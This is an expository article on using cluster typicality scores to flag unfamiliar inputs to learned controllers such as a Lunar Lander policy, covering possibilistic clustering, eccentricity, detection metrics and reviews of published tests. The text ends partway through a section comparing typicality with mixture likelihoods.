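# Typicality scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs to learned controllers

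## What makes an input unfamiliar to a learned controller, and how is detection measured?

A typicality score is a number from 0 to 1 that rates how well an input represents the groups of similar points in a body of data. Such a score could be used to warn when a learned controller receives an unfamiliar input. A learned controller is a function, fitted from data or experience, that maps observations to actions. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the controller is usually called a policy. A policy returns an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, warn of silent failures, in which a wrong prediction leads to a harmful action without warning. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*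 (2026), robots in settings that nobody can fully control will inevitably meet unfamiliar inputs, even as their policies grow more capable.

A low typicality score might flag unfamiliar inputs in time. Testing this requires a definition of "unfamiliar" and a way to count successes and false alarms.

### A lander with a dead sensor

Lunar Lander is a small simulated task in Gymnasium, a software library for reinforcement learning. A craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad. According to Gymnasium's documentation page, *Lunar Lander*, the controller receives eight numbers at each step: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt angle, angular velocity, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground. It then chooses one of four actions: do nothing, fire the left orientation engine, fire the main engine, or fire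 the right orientation engine. The controller loses 100 points for a crash and earns 100 for a safe landing, with smaller rewards for a slow, upright approach. The return is the total reward over a flight, and a return of at least 200 points counts as a solution.

Most controllers for this task are neural networks, with too much arithmetic to follow by hand. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, distilled one such network into four linear formulas, one per action, which together keep 99.1% of the network's return. Each formula multiplies the eight readings by fixed weights and adds them up. The formula for the right orientation engine is

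f = 2.95 − 10.4x − 0.643y − 20.9vₓ + 10.1vᵧ + 42.1θ + 44.2ω − 4.53c_L − 0.994c_R

where x and y are the position, vₓ and vᵧ the velocities, θ the tilt, ω the angular velocity, and c_L and c_R the leg flags. To get the probability of an action, one divides e^f for that action by the sum of e^f over all four. The craft takes the most probable action.

Suppose the craft is above the pad at height 0.5 and sinks at a speed of 0.2, with a tilt of 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) and every other reading at zero. Now the tilt sensor dies and reports 0. Qian and colleagues' formulas give these outputs:

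| Action | Total, working sensor | Probability | Total, dead sensor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5.17 | under 0.01% | −3.95 | 0.07% |
| Left orientation engine | −12.44 | under 0.01% | 0.13 | 4% |
| Main engine | 4.38 | 0.01% | 3.22 | 89% |
| Right orientation engine | 13.24 | 99.99% | 0.61 | 7% |

The controller rights the craft when the sensor works, but when the sensor is dead, it fires the main engine with a probability of 89%, which drives the tilted craft sideways. Someone looking only at the four probabilities would not suspect a fault.

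The damage over a whole flight can be large. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) clamped sensors to zero at a random moment, and their lander's average return fell from 213.5 to 124.4. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) tested the same type of fault on their own controller, and its return fell from 222 to 30. They could not reproduce the earlier paper's results, so the difference between the two drops may come from the set-up as much as from the controllers.

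### Terms for describing the data

An input is in-distribution if it is drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For the lander, the training data are the states it passes through on healthy flights. An anomaly score is any number that rises as an input looks less like the training data. Typicality falls instead, so 1 minus the typicality can serve as an anomaly score.

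Such a score can use the eight raw readings or a representation, the vector of internal activations that a neural network computes from an input. In either space, the training points tend to form clusters of similar points, such as "high and falling" or "upright, just above the pad". A prototype is a point that represents a cluster, either the cluster's centre or a real example from it.

Covariance measures how two readings vary together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means. In healthy flights, tilt and angular velocity should have a negative covariance, because a good controller rotates a tilted craft back toward upright. A craft that leans left while still rotating left would be unusual, even if both readings are within their normal ranges.

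### Three kinds of shift

Control research has no settled definition of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the many independent causes of such inputs, from noisy sensors to altered physics. Separating strange observations, changed dynamics and slow drift is useful for a warning score because they leave different traces in the data.

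Strange observations are readings, or combinations of readings, that did not occur in training. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "sensory anomaly" for a fault that changes what the controller receives but not the physics. One of Danesh and Fern's faults multiplies a lander reading by three, so a sinking speed of 0.6 arrives as 1.8, which may be immediately noticeable.

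The dynamics, the rule that turns the current state and action into the next state, can change while observations still look ordinary. Stronger gravity, wind or a weak engine all alter this rule. Nasvytis and colleagues call such a change a semantic anomaly. In Danesh and Fern's lander tests, changes to wind, gravity and engine power reduced the average return more than sensor faults did, to between 81 and 118, compared with between 124 and 186 for the sensor faults.

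Slow drift can affect sensors or dynamics. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) imitates mechanical wear by multiplying every change in the lander's state by a factor that climbs over 200 steps, so the first part of the fault is almost indistinguishable from healthy flight. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of dust on a camera lens, which produces the same error frame after frame instead of random scatter. They simulate this with noise in which each error is a fixed share of the previous one (95% in their illustration) plus a small random part. Each frame may look normal on its own, and a score that treats frames separately ignores the evidence in their sequence.

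### Why a score on single states misses changed dynamics

If a fault alters the dynamics but the craft still passes through the same states equally often, then any score g(s) that depends only on the current state s has exactly the same distribution before and after the fault. No such score, including typicality, can detect the fault.

For example, suppose a craft is in free fall with a vertical velocity of −0.200. The simulation runs at fifty steps per second, so the next reading is −0.227 under the default gravity of 10 and −0.232 under a gravity of 12, the strongest setting that Gymnasium allows. Both speeds are ordinary, so a score can detect the change in gravity only if it compares consecutive readings and accounts for which engine fired.

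In practice the condition seldom holds exactly. Altered physics usually carries the craft into states it would otherwise avoid, and a score on single states then reacts to these consequences some time after the fault began. But a very good controller can keep the system out of such states. Haider and colleagues tested a controller that balances a pole on a cart, and it countered strong disturbances so well that its return fell by only 2%. They attribute most detectors' poor results on this task to the fact that the system never left the region where its training data were dense.

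Some sensor faults are hard to detect for the same reason. One fault from Mittag and colleagues replaces each recorded state with a state from up to ten steps earlier, so every reading is genuine and only the timing is wrong. The dead tilt sensor is also hard to detect at first, because an upright craft sinking slowly over the pad is a very ordinary state. The readings contradict each other only later, when sideways speed builds up and the tilt still reads zero.

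### How control differs from image classification

Much of the work on OOD detection comes from image classification, where the classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. Mittag and colleagues stress that a controller, in contrast, helps generate its own future inputs, because every action alters the next state. A poor action can therefore lead to a less familiar state, where the next action is even less reliable.

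Such errors compounded in Qian and colleagues' experiments. Besides the four formulas, they tried to copy the same lander network with one linear formula whose output they rounded to the nearest action. Its errors accumulated over the flight until the craft crashed, and its return was −258% of the original's. Frequent agreement with the original doesn't guarantee a similar return either, evidently because it matters a great deal in which states a controller goes wrong. When they copied a network trained by a different method, a decision tree chose the same action in 78% of states and achieved 46% of the network's return, whereas a four-formula copy agreed in only 73% of states and achieved 198%.

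Classification also has a convenient definition of an OOD input, which is an image from a class that training did not include. Haider and colleagues point out that control has no such labels, since several different actions can be equally good in the same state. They instead define OOD inputs by severe changes to the task, and they tested minor changes for comparison. When they altered physical parameters or actions by about 1%, returns on four simulated tasks changed by at most 1%. They consider it acceptable for a detector to miss such small changes.

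A controller can succeed on an unfamiliar input and fail on a familiar one. Robotics research increasingly tries to predict failure directly. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) object that existing monitors commonly estimate risk from current observations or the policy's internal signals, without predicting the outcome of a proposed action. The same objection applies to typicality scores, which rate the input without predicting outcomes.

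### Measuring detection

To test an anomaly score, researchers compute it for inputs whose true status they know. Here are ten invented scores, five from healthy flights and five from flights with a fault:

| Anomaly score | True status | In-distribution inputs with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | in-distribution | |
| 0.10 | in-distribution | |
| 0.20 | in-distribution | |
| 0.30 | OOD | 3 |
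| 0.35 | in-distribution | |
| 0.55 | OOD | 4 |
| 0.60 | in-distribution | |
| 0.70 | OOD | 5 |
| 0.85 | OOD | 5 |
| 0.95 | OOD | 5 |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs detected against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold varies. This area equals the probability that a random OOD input has a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution one. The table contains 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs, and the OOD input scores higher in 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88. A score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

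AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all ten would leave it at 0.88. A result for one score therefore holds for any other score that ranks inputs in the same order, which is why tests of close equivalents can provide some evidence about typicality.

FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs. With only five OOD inputs, this means catching all five, which requires a threshold of 0.30. Two of the five in-distribution inputs score above that, at 0.35 and 0.60, so the FPR95 is 40%. A useless score would get about 95%. A seemingly good AUROC can therefore accompany an unacceptable false-alarm rate. At fifty steps per second, an FPR95 of 40% means twenty false alarms per second of healthy flight.

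Unlike a photograph's score, a flight's score can change over time even when nothing is wrong, because a craft near the ground is in a different state from one at the top of the screen. If faults always start late, a detector that only tracks elapsed time will get a good AUROC. Mittag and colleagues checked for this by labelling the last two-thirds of fault-free flights as faulty. One detector, which measures how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, reached an AUROC of 0.81 on these flights. They therefore compare each score after the start of a fault with a score from a healthy flight at the same time step. With this comparison, that detector's average AUROC over nine faults dropped from 0.90 to 0.54, close to chance.

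Detection delay is the number of time steps between the start of a fault and the first alarm. The average delay depends on how missed faults are counted. Mittag and colleagues assign each missed fault a delay of 334 steps, the full remainder of the flight. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026), a paper on monitoring robot models, defines mean detection time over only the failed runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. If a detector catches half of all faults after 10 steps and misses the rest, its mean delay is 172 steps with the misses included and 10 without them.

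### Near and far OOD inputs

All of these measures depend on how far the test inputs lie from the training data. Near OOD inputs resemble the training data closely, and far OOD inputs do not. There is no fixed line between them, but the size of many simulated faults can be adjusted, and a published AUROC means little unless that size is reported with it. Mittag and colleagues multiplied each change in the lander's state by a constant and tested a detector that predicts the next state from the current state and action (so not a typicality score). When changes were 15% larger than normal, the detector's AUROC was 0.61 and its FPR95 was 70%. When they were 2.2 times as large as normal, its AUROC was 0.93 and its FPR95 was 17%.

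Near faults can be harmful, though Haider and colleagues' 1% changes were not. When Danesh and Fern changed gravity for their lander from its nominal 9.8 to a value between 9 and 10, the average return fell from 213.5 to 100.5.

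## How is typicality computed from clusters?

A score used to detect unfamiliar inputs should fall as an input moves away from all of the training data. Fuzzy c-means, a standard method for relating points to several clusters, produces membership values that do not behave this way. Typicality was first introduced to fix this problem.

### Memberships that must sum to one

The simplest clustering algorithms put each point in exactly one cluster. Fuzzy c-means divides each point among all the clusters, in shares called memberships that must sum to one. The membership of a point in cluster i is

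uᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ (dᵢ²/dⱼ²)^(1/(m−1))

where dᵢ is the distance from the point to the centre of cluster i, and the sum runs over all clusters j. The fuzzifier m is a number above 1 that controls how evenly the shares spread.

This formula uses only ratios of distances, so a point equally far from two centres has a membership of 0.5 in each cluster, however far away it is. The table below shows this for two clusters with centres at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and a fuzzifier of 2. The last column gives typicalities, calculated with a scale parameter η (eta) of 4.

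| Point | Memberships in the two clusters | Typicalities for the two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.94 and 0.06 | 0.50 and 0.06 |
| (−2, 0) | 0.97 and 0.03 | 0.50 and 0.03 |
| (5, 0) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.14 and 0.14 |
| (−20, 0) | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.01 and 0.004 |
| (5, 100) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.0004 and 0.0004 |

The points (5, 0) and (5, 100) have identical memberships, although the second is twenty times as far from both centres. The point (−20, 0) has a membership of 0.69 in the first cluster. Ferraro and Giordani (2011), in *On possibilistic clustering with repulsion constraints for imprecise data*, explain that an outlier gets a high membership whenever one centre is much closer than the rest, even if all of them are far away. They suggest reading memberships as degrees of sharing. Keller and Krishnapuram (1993), in *Possibilistic clustering for shape recognition*, argue that such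 memberships do not match the intuitive idea of belonging, and that the algorithms have considerable trouble with noisy data.

A lander state with absurd readings would have the same problem. Fuzzy c-means would still give it memberships that add up to 1 across clusters such as "high and falling" and "upright, just above the pad".

### The possibilistic formula

In *A possibilistic approach to clustering* (1993), Krishnapuram and Keller dropped the requirement that the values sum to one. They interpret each value as a degree of possibility, meaning how compatible the point is with the cluster's prototype. Later papers call this value typicality. Its formula is

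u = 1 / (1 + (d²/η)^(1/(m−1)))

where d is the distance to the prototype. No other cluster appears in it. For the point (5, 0), d² is 25, so the typicality is 1/(1 + 25/4), or about 0.14. For (5, 100), d² is 10,025 and the typicality is about 0.0004. The points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) both have a typicality of 0.5 for the first cluster because they are equally far from its centre, whereas their memberships differ.

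The formula is the solution to a small minimisation problem. For each point and cluster, the algorithm looks for the u that minimises

uᵐd² + η(1 − u)ᵐ

The first term penalises a high typicality for a distant point. On its own, it would make zero the best typicality for every point, so the second term penalises low typicality. Setting the derivative to zero gives ((1 − u)/u)^(m−1) = d²/η, and solving for u gives the formula above.

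The parameter η is the squared distance at which typicality equals one half. With η = 4, that happens at a distance of 2. The fuzzifier controls how sharply typicality falls around this distance:

| Fuzzifier m | Typicality at half that distance | At that distance | At twice that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.999999 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
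| 3 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

In *Single-pass Possibilistic Clustering with Damped Window Footprints*, Dale and Keller (2026) model two circular clusters that almost touch. With a fuzzifier of 1.1, their model covers one circle tightly without giving high typicality to points in the other, which a Gaussian (bell-shaped) model cannot do. They recommend a fuzzifier of about 1.5 for most data.

For a single cluster, η and m do not affect how the formula ranks inputs, because typicality always falls with distance. η matters more with several clusters, because the same distance gives a higher typicality for a broad cluster with a large η than for a compact one.

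### How the clusters are fitted

Typicalities and cluster centres depend on each other, so the algorithm alternates between computing them. It starts from a guess at the centres and computes the typicality of every training point. It then moves each centre to the average of all points, weighted by uᵐ, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving.

For the numbers −1, 0, 1 and 20, with one cluster centred at 0, a fuzzifier of 2 and η = 1, the typicalities are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.0025. The next centre is about 0.0001, whereas the ordinary average of the numbers is 5. Stray points in the training data therefore have little influence on the centres, which is useful if a controller's recorded flights include a few sensor glitches.

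The algorithm also needs a value of η for each cluster. According to Xenaki, Koutroumbas and Rontogiannis (2014), in *A Novel Adaptive Possibilistic Clustering Algorithm*, the common strategy is to run fuzzy c-means first and set η to the average squared distance of the points from the centre, weighted by their memberships, which is in effect the cluster's variance. They warn that a poor choice of η can make the algorithm overlook a sparse cluster beside a dense one, or treat the whole data set as a single cluster.

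Xenaki and colleagues use a variant in which typicality is exp(−d²/η), which falls much faster at long range than the original version. A typicality of 0.05 corresponds to d² = 3η in the exponential version and to d² = 19η in the original version with a fuzzifier of 2, so a threshold chosen for one version doesn't work for the other.

### Coincident clusters

Because typicalities for different clusters are independent, nothing keeps the prototypes apart. Barni, Cappellini and Mecocci (1996) reported that the algorithm has an undesirable tendency to produce coincident clusters, in which several prototypes end up in the same place. Ferraro and Giordani explain that the objective function is a sum of separate terms, one per cluster, and the algorithm can minimise each without regard to the others. If two prototypes start near the same dense region, both move to its centre, and in the worst case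 all the prototypes end up there.

A duplicate prototype harms a warning score mainly by leaving a group of training points without a prototype. Ordinary inputs from that group then get low typicalities and set off false alarms.

Krishnapuram and Keller responded to the criticism in *The possibilistic C-means algorithm* (1996), and Ferraro and Giordani credit them with the simple remedy of starting from the fuzzy c-means solution. Ferraro and Giordani themselves prefer to add a repulsion term to the objective function. This term grows without limit as two prototypes approach each other. Xenaki and colleagues deliberately start with too many clusters. They update η in every round, using only the points most compatible with each cluster, and remove a cluster when its η shrinks to zero. Their method can therefore estimate the number of clusters as well as their positions.

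### Correlated readings

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, which suits round clusters but not readings that vary together, such as the lander's tilt and angular velocity. Dale and Keller replace the ordinary distance with the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales distances by the covariance of the data:

u = 1 / (1 + [(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]^(1/(m−1)))

Here x is the input, μ is the cluster's mean and Σ is its covariance matrix. The formula has no separate η because Σ already sets the scale. If Σ equals η times the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the original.

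Suppose that tilt and angular velocity, in rescaled units, each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.8. A craft with a tilt of 1 and an angular velocity of −1 is returning to upright. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.1, so with a fuzzifier of 2 its typicality is 0.47. If the craft has the same tilt but an angular velocity of +1, it is tipping over. Its squared distance is then 10, and its typicality is 0.09. Euclidean distance would give both states the same typicality.

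The drawback of Dale and Keller's method is that it has to estimate many values. In a test with 1,024-dimensional data, it had to estimate over a million covariance entries per cluster from a stream of only 1,024 points. It still clustered these data well because the groups were compact and far apart, but Dale and Keller recommend reducing the number of dimensions first.

Very small typicalities are awkward to compare, so Dale and Keller also use the negative log typicality, −ln u. It is 0 at the prototype and rises without limit as typicality falls, so it can serve directly as an anomaly score. For the nearest cluster in the first example, the score is 2.0 at (5, 0), 4.6 at (−20, 0) and 7.8 at (5, 100). A score of 3 corresponds to a typicality of about 0.05, which occurs at a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 with a fuzzifier of 1.5 and 4.4 with a fuzzifier of 2.

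### Angelov's eccentricity and data density

Plamen Angelov, a computer scientist at Lancaster University, arrived at a typicality score by another route. Angelov (2014), in *Outside the Box*, begins with the distances between all pairs of points. The eccentricity of a point is twice the sum of its distances to all the others, divided by the total of these sums over all points. Its typicality is 1 minus its eccentricity. Angelov's example is three temperatures in degrees Celsius:

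| Temperature | Sum of distances | Eccentricity | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 36/40 = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 20/40 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 24/40 = 0.6 | 0.4 |

To find anomalies among k points, Angelov halves their eccentricities so that they sum to one, and suspects any point whose halved eccentricity exceeds 1/k. Here only the temperature of 20 exceeds one third, with 0.45. But k numbers that sum to one average 1/k, so some point always exceeds this threshold unless all the halved eccentricities are equal. When Angelov adds a fourth temperature of 17, the halved eccentricities of 20 and 10 are 0.30 and 0.27. Both exceed one quarter, so half of the data are now suspect.

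A stricter threshold follows from using squared distances. Eccentricity then simplifies to

ξ = 1/k + d²/(kσ²)

where d is the distance from the mean of all points and σ² is the average squared distance from that mean. Only a running mean and variance are necessary, so the calculation is fast enough for streams of data. da Silva, Coutinho and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware Architecture Proposal for TEDA algorithm to Data Streaming Anomaly Detection*, designed a circuit for it. They flag a point if half its eccentricity exceeds (n² + 1)/(2k), where n is a number the user chooses. Substituting the formula for ξ shows that this happens exactly when d exceeds nσ, so the rule flags points more than n standard deviations from the mean.

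In *Anomaly detection based on eccentricity analysis* (2014), Angelov proves this agreement with the traditional rule and stresses that eccentricity needs no assumption about the distribution. Chebyshev's inequality justifies the rule, because at most 1/n² of any distribution lies more than n standard deviations from its mean. For n = 3, this allows up to 11% of ordinary points to cause false alarms, compared with about 0.3% for a single reading with a normal distribution. At the lander's fifty steps per second, 11% would be five or six false alarms every second. With n = 3, the rule also cannot flag any point until at least eleven have arrived, because a point among ten cannot lie more than three standard deviations from a mean that includes it.

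Typicality in this sense is hard to compare between data sets because it approaches 1 for every point as the number of points, k, grows. In a set of 10,000 points, even a point ten standard deviations from the mean has a typicality of 0.99.

Data density, a related quantity in Angelov's later work, avoids this problem. Angelov and Soares (2019), in *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, define it as

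D = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²)

This is Krishnapuram and Keller's formula with a fuzzifier of 2 and η = σ². The usual estimate of η is an average squared distance from the centre, so the two approaches give the same score for a single cluster. A point three standard deviations from the mean has a density of 0.1, no matter how many points there are.

### One word with several meanings

Angelov's use of "typicality" changes from paper to paper. In *Outside the Box*, it is the complement of eccentricity, a number from 0 to 1. *Typicality Distribution Function* offers a typicality function as an alternative to the probability density function, the curve that shows how probability is spread over possible values. *Empirical Data Analysis* moves from eccentricity to density and then to a "multimodal typicality" for data with several peaks. In the later *Empirical data analytics* (Angelov, Gu and Kangin, 2017),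 typicality is a normalised quantity that resembles probability.

In Angelov and Soares's paper, typicality is the sum of the clusters' data densities, weighted by cluster size and divided by the integral of that sum, so that the area under the curve is 1. Its height therefore depends on the units, and a low value need not mean that an input is unusual. For one cluster and one reading, the value at the centre is 1/(πσ), which is 0.03 if σ is 10 and 3.2 if σ is 0.1. In two or more dimensions, the integral of 1/(1 + d²/σ²) over the whole space is infinite, so this normalisation requires a formula that falls faster with distance or treating each reading separately.

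When typicality means a rating from 0 to 1 for a single cluster, it corresponds to the data density D, not to this later typicality.

### From several clusters to one score

A single density computed from all of the data can be highest where there are no points. If equal numbers of points surround (0, 0) and (10, 0), their overall mean is (5, 0). The density there is 1, the maximum, although the region may be empty. Angelov and Gu (2019), in *Anomaly Detection*, use two stages for this kind of reason. They first select suspected anomalies using all of the data, then form local groups from these suspects to find anomalies that are only unusual locally.

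When each cluster has its own typicality score, the simplest way to combine the scores is to take the maximum. An input then counts as familiar if it is highly typical of at least one cluster. Angelov and Soares use the maximum to classify images, comparing each image with the prototypes of every class.

The alternative to taking the maximum is to add or average the typicalities. The points (5, 0) and (−5, 0) are equally far from their nearest centre, so the maximum gives both a score of 0.14. The sum gives (5, 0) a score of 0.28 and (−5, 0) only 0.16, because (5, 0) is also fairly close to the second cluster. Whether the higher score makes sense depends on the data, since a lander state halfway between two familiar situations might be a normal transition or might never occur.

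Averages also have a problem when there are many clusters. An input at the centre of one cluster and far from all others has a maximum typicality of 1 but an average of only about 1/c, where c is the number of clusters. With more than twenty well-separated clusters, every input would have an average below 0.05.

### A test on outlier detection

In *Two novel outlier detection approaches based on unsupervised possibilistic and fuzzy clustering*, Cebeci et al. (2022) tested typicality as an outlier score on tables of measurements rather than data from learned controllers. They used a clustering algorithm that combines fuzzy memberships with an exponential typicality, in which all clusters share one scale computed from the variance of the whole data set.

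Two rules for flagging unfamiliar points were compared. The average rule flags a point if its average typicality over all clusters is at or below a threshold. The maximum rule flags a point only if its typicality is at or below the threshold for every cluster. Because the average never exceeds the maximum, the average rule flags at least as many points at the same threshold.

The first data set had 120 normal points in four clusters and ten artificial outliers, with three measurements per point. Cebeci and colleagues ran the algorithm with different numbers of clusters:

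| Clusters fitted | Outliers found, average rule | False alarms, average rule | Outliers found, maximum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 2 | 8 of 10 |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 9 of 10 |
| 5 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 5 of 10 |
| 6 | 8 of 10 | 1 | 5 of 10 |

The maximum rule caused no false alarms. The average rule made no errors with the correct number of clusters. With five clusters, two neighbouring outliers formed their own cluster, so their typicality rose and the average rule missed them. Cebeci and colleagues catch such points by also checking for unusually small clusters. This check is necessary in practice because three of the four statistical indices they used to choose the number of clusters gave five as the best number.

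On the same data, a detector based on distances between representative points also flagged the ten outliers and no other points. Local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, found eight and raised two false alarms. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged 45 points, probably because it fits one centre to data with four clusters.

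The second data set had 45 points in two clusters. An earlier study had identified seven of the points as outliers. With two clusters, the average rule found four of the seven and the maximum rule found three. The average rule matched the earlier study only with five clusters.

Cebeci and colleagues then turned to five real data sets with known outliers. These are the numbers of points that the average rule flagged:

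| Data set | Points | Known outliers | Flagged at 1% | Flagged at 2.5% | Flagged at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 367 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 21 |
| Letters | 1,600 | 100 | 40 | 190 | 491 |
| Handwritten digits | 809 | 90 | 100 | 180 | 239 |
| Satellite images | 5,100 | 75 | 78 | 153 | 372 |
| Wine | 129 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 16 |

They conclude that the average rule with a threshold of 1% found all the outliers in the breast cancer, digit and satellite data. The counts do not establish this, since 78 flagged points might not include all 75 true outliers, but they do limit how accurate the rule can have been. At 5%, at least 391 of the 491 flagged letters must be false alarms, which is 26% of the normal letters. At 1%, the rule can have found no more than 40 of the 100 outlying letters and 2 of the 10 outlying wines. No single threshold gave a sensible count for all five data sets, and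 nobody could have told which threshold to use without already knowing the outliers.

The data used to fit the clusters included the outliers, which made the task harder in one respect than controller monitoring, where prototypes can come from healthy flights alone.

### New classes in a stream of data

Several algorithms compute typicality for inputs that arrive one at a time, as a controller's do. *StreamSoNG* (Wu, Keller and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an underwater vehicle that must recognise types of seafloor, including new ones. The algorithm represents each known class by ten prototypes. For each new input, it computes typicalities for the nearest prototypes and averages them within each class, weighting each by how firmly its prototype belongs to the class. It then takes the highest class score after a small rescaling. If this score is above 0.1, the algorithm gives the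 input that class's label and moves the nearby prototypes slightly toward it. Otherwise, it adds the input to a list of outliers. When more than thirty outliers form a compact group, the group becomes a new class.

Wu and colleagues set η to an average distance between prototypes but divide the squared distance by it, so typicality depends on the units. If a change of units makes all readings ten times larger, d²/η also becomes ten times larger, and every input looks less typical.

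On four artificial data sets in which new classes appear partway through the stream, the algorithm labelled between 86% and 98% of points correctly. DenStream, a density-based clustering algorithm, labelled slightly more points correctly when the classes were far apart (100% against 98%) but far fewer when they overlapped (7% against 86%). Three classifiers that cannot detect new classes labelled at most 33% of points correctly on any data set.

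The fifth test used photographs of textures. Wu and colleagues began with 400 images of pebbles and bricks, then presented 600 more of pebbles, bricks and plaid fabric. A neural network reduced each image to 512 features and a second one compressed these to 16, so the test measured typicality in a learned representation. The algorithm discovered the plaid class and correctly labelled 81.3% of the images, and 95.7% of those with a typicality above 0.2. The classifier was therefore less reliable on images with low typicality, but the benefit of knowing this depends on how many images fall below 0.2, which Wu and colleagues don't report.

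The threshold can also adapt to earlier scores. *Novelty Detection and Learning with Extremely Weak Supervision* (Soares and Angelov, 2019) compares each input's best prototype score, based on data density, with the running average of such scores on known data. The method flags a possible new class when the score drops more than three standard deviations below that average. Soares and Angelov tested it on road scenes, leaving out all rainy-day images during training. A conventional neural network classified one rainy scene as night with almost 90% confidence. The method's scores fell abruptly when the rainy images arrived, and it created a new class for them. Soares and Angelov report 99.12% accuracy on the unlabelled images, but no AUROC or false-alarm rate for the warning.

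Such methods can depend heavily on their parameters. In *A Possibilistic Fuzzy Approach for Novelty Detection*, Akhmedova, Stanovov and colleagues (2022) improved an existing detector for data streams by letting it adjust the number of clusters per class automatically. The new version beat the original on artificial data, but they found both sensitive to parameter choice.

Dale and Keller's algorithm clusters streaming data and does not raise alarms, but it shows how a model can keep up with changing data. Every new point starts as its own small cluster. When the number of clusters exceeds a limit, typically 30 or 50, the algorithm removes or merges a cluster no longer represented among recent points, or else merges the two most similar clusters. Older points can count for less. In one experiment, a point's influence on its cluster halved about every seven steps.

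This ability to adapt is a drawback when a fault causes the inputs to change. At fifty steps per second, a lander with a dead sensor could send StreamSoNG thirty similar outliers in 0.6 seconds. The faulty readings could then form a new class, and their typicality would rise as if they were normal. Wu and colleagues allow for a person to name or reject a new class, but there is little time to do that while a lander is falling. A monitor for a learned controller is safer with prototypes that stay fixed after training.

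## Does typicality measure anything that distance and likelihood do not?

Many published tests of OOD detection use distances or likelihoods rather than cluster typicality. Their results apply to typicality only if the scores rank inputs in the same order. The order is always the same for one cluster, but for several clusters it depends on how one sets the scales and combines the scores.

### One cluster

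For a single cluster, typicality falls as the distance d from the prototype grows, because d appears only in the denominator of Krishnapuram and Keller's formula. Distance and 1 minus typicality therefore rank all inputs identically, so they have the same AUROC and FPR95.

The exponential version of typicality, Angelov's data density and the negative log typicality also give this ranking, because each of them only rises or only falls with distance. So does the likelihood under a Gaussian model, if d is the Mahalanobis distance. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus d²/2. The scores differ only in how fast they fall:

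| Mahalanobis distance | Typicality (fuzzifier 2) | Gaussian density relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.000004 |

### Several clusters

Suppose that all clusters share the same fuzzifier m and that an input's score is its maximum typicality. The same decreasing function then applies to dᵢ²/ηᵢ for every cluster i, so the highest typicality comes from the cluster with the smallest value:

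maxᵢ uᵢ = 1 / (1 + (minᵢ dᵢ²/ηᵢ)^(1/(m−1)))

The maximum typicality thus ranks inputs by their smallest scaled distance, dᵢ/√ηᵢ. In Dale and Keller's version, this is the smallest Mahalanobis distance to any cluster centre. A well-known image classification detector has this form, with one cluster per class. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes its score as the minimum Mahalanobis distance to any class centroid.

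Typicality can rank inputs differently from plain distance because each cluster has its own scale, η. Suppose a compact cluster has η = 1 and a broad one has η = 25. With a fuzzifier of 2, an input at a distance of 2 from the compact centre has a typicality of 0.20, and an input at a distance of 6 from the broad centre has a typicality of 0.41. The second input is more typical even though it is farther from its nearest centre. Unequal fuzzifiers can change the ranking further, because typicality then falls at a different rate around each centre.

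Adding typicalities instead of taking the maximum can also change the ranking, depending on the formula. For example, if clusters are centred at (0, 0) and (10, 0), both with η = 4, the original formula with a fuzzifier of 2 gives (5, 0) a sum of 0.28 and (−4, 0) a sum of 0.22, so (5, 0) ranks as more familiar. The exponential version gives sums of 0.004 and 0.018, so (−4, 0) ranks as more familiar. Under the maximum rule, both formulas rank (−4, 0) as more familiar.

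The choice of clusters matters at least as much. With a fixed threshold, η and m also affect which inputs raise an alarm, even when the ranking stays the same.

### How typicality differs from a mixture likelihood

A Gaussian mixture model describes data as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters. The model's density depends on how much volume each cluster fills, but typicality is 1 at every cluster's centre.

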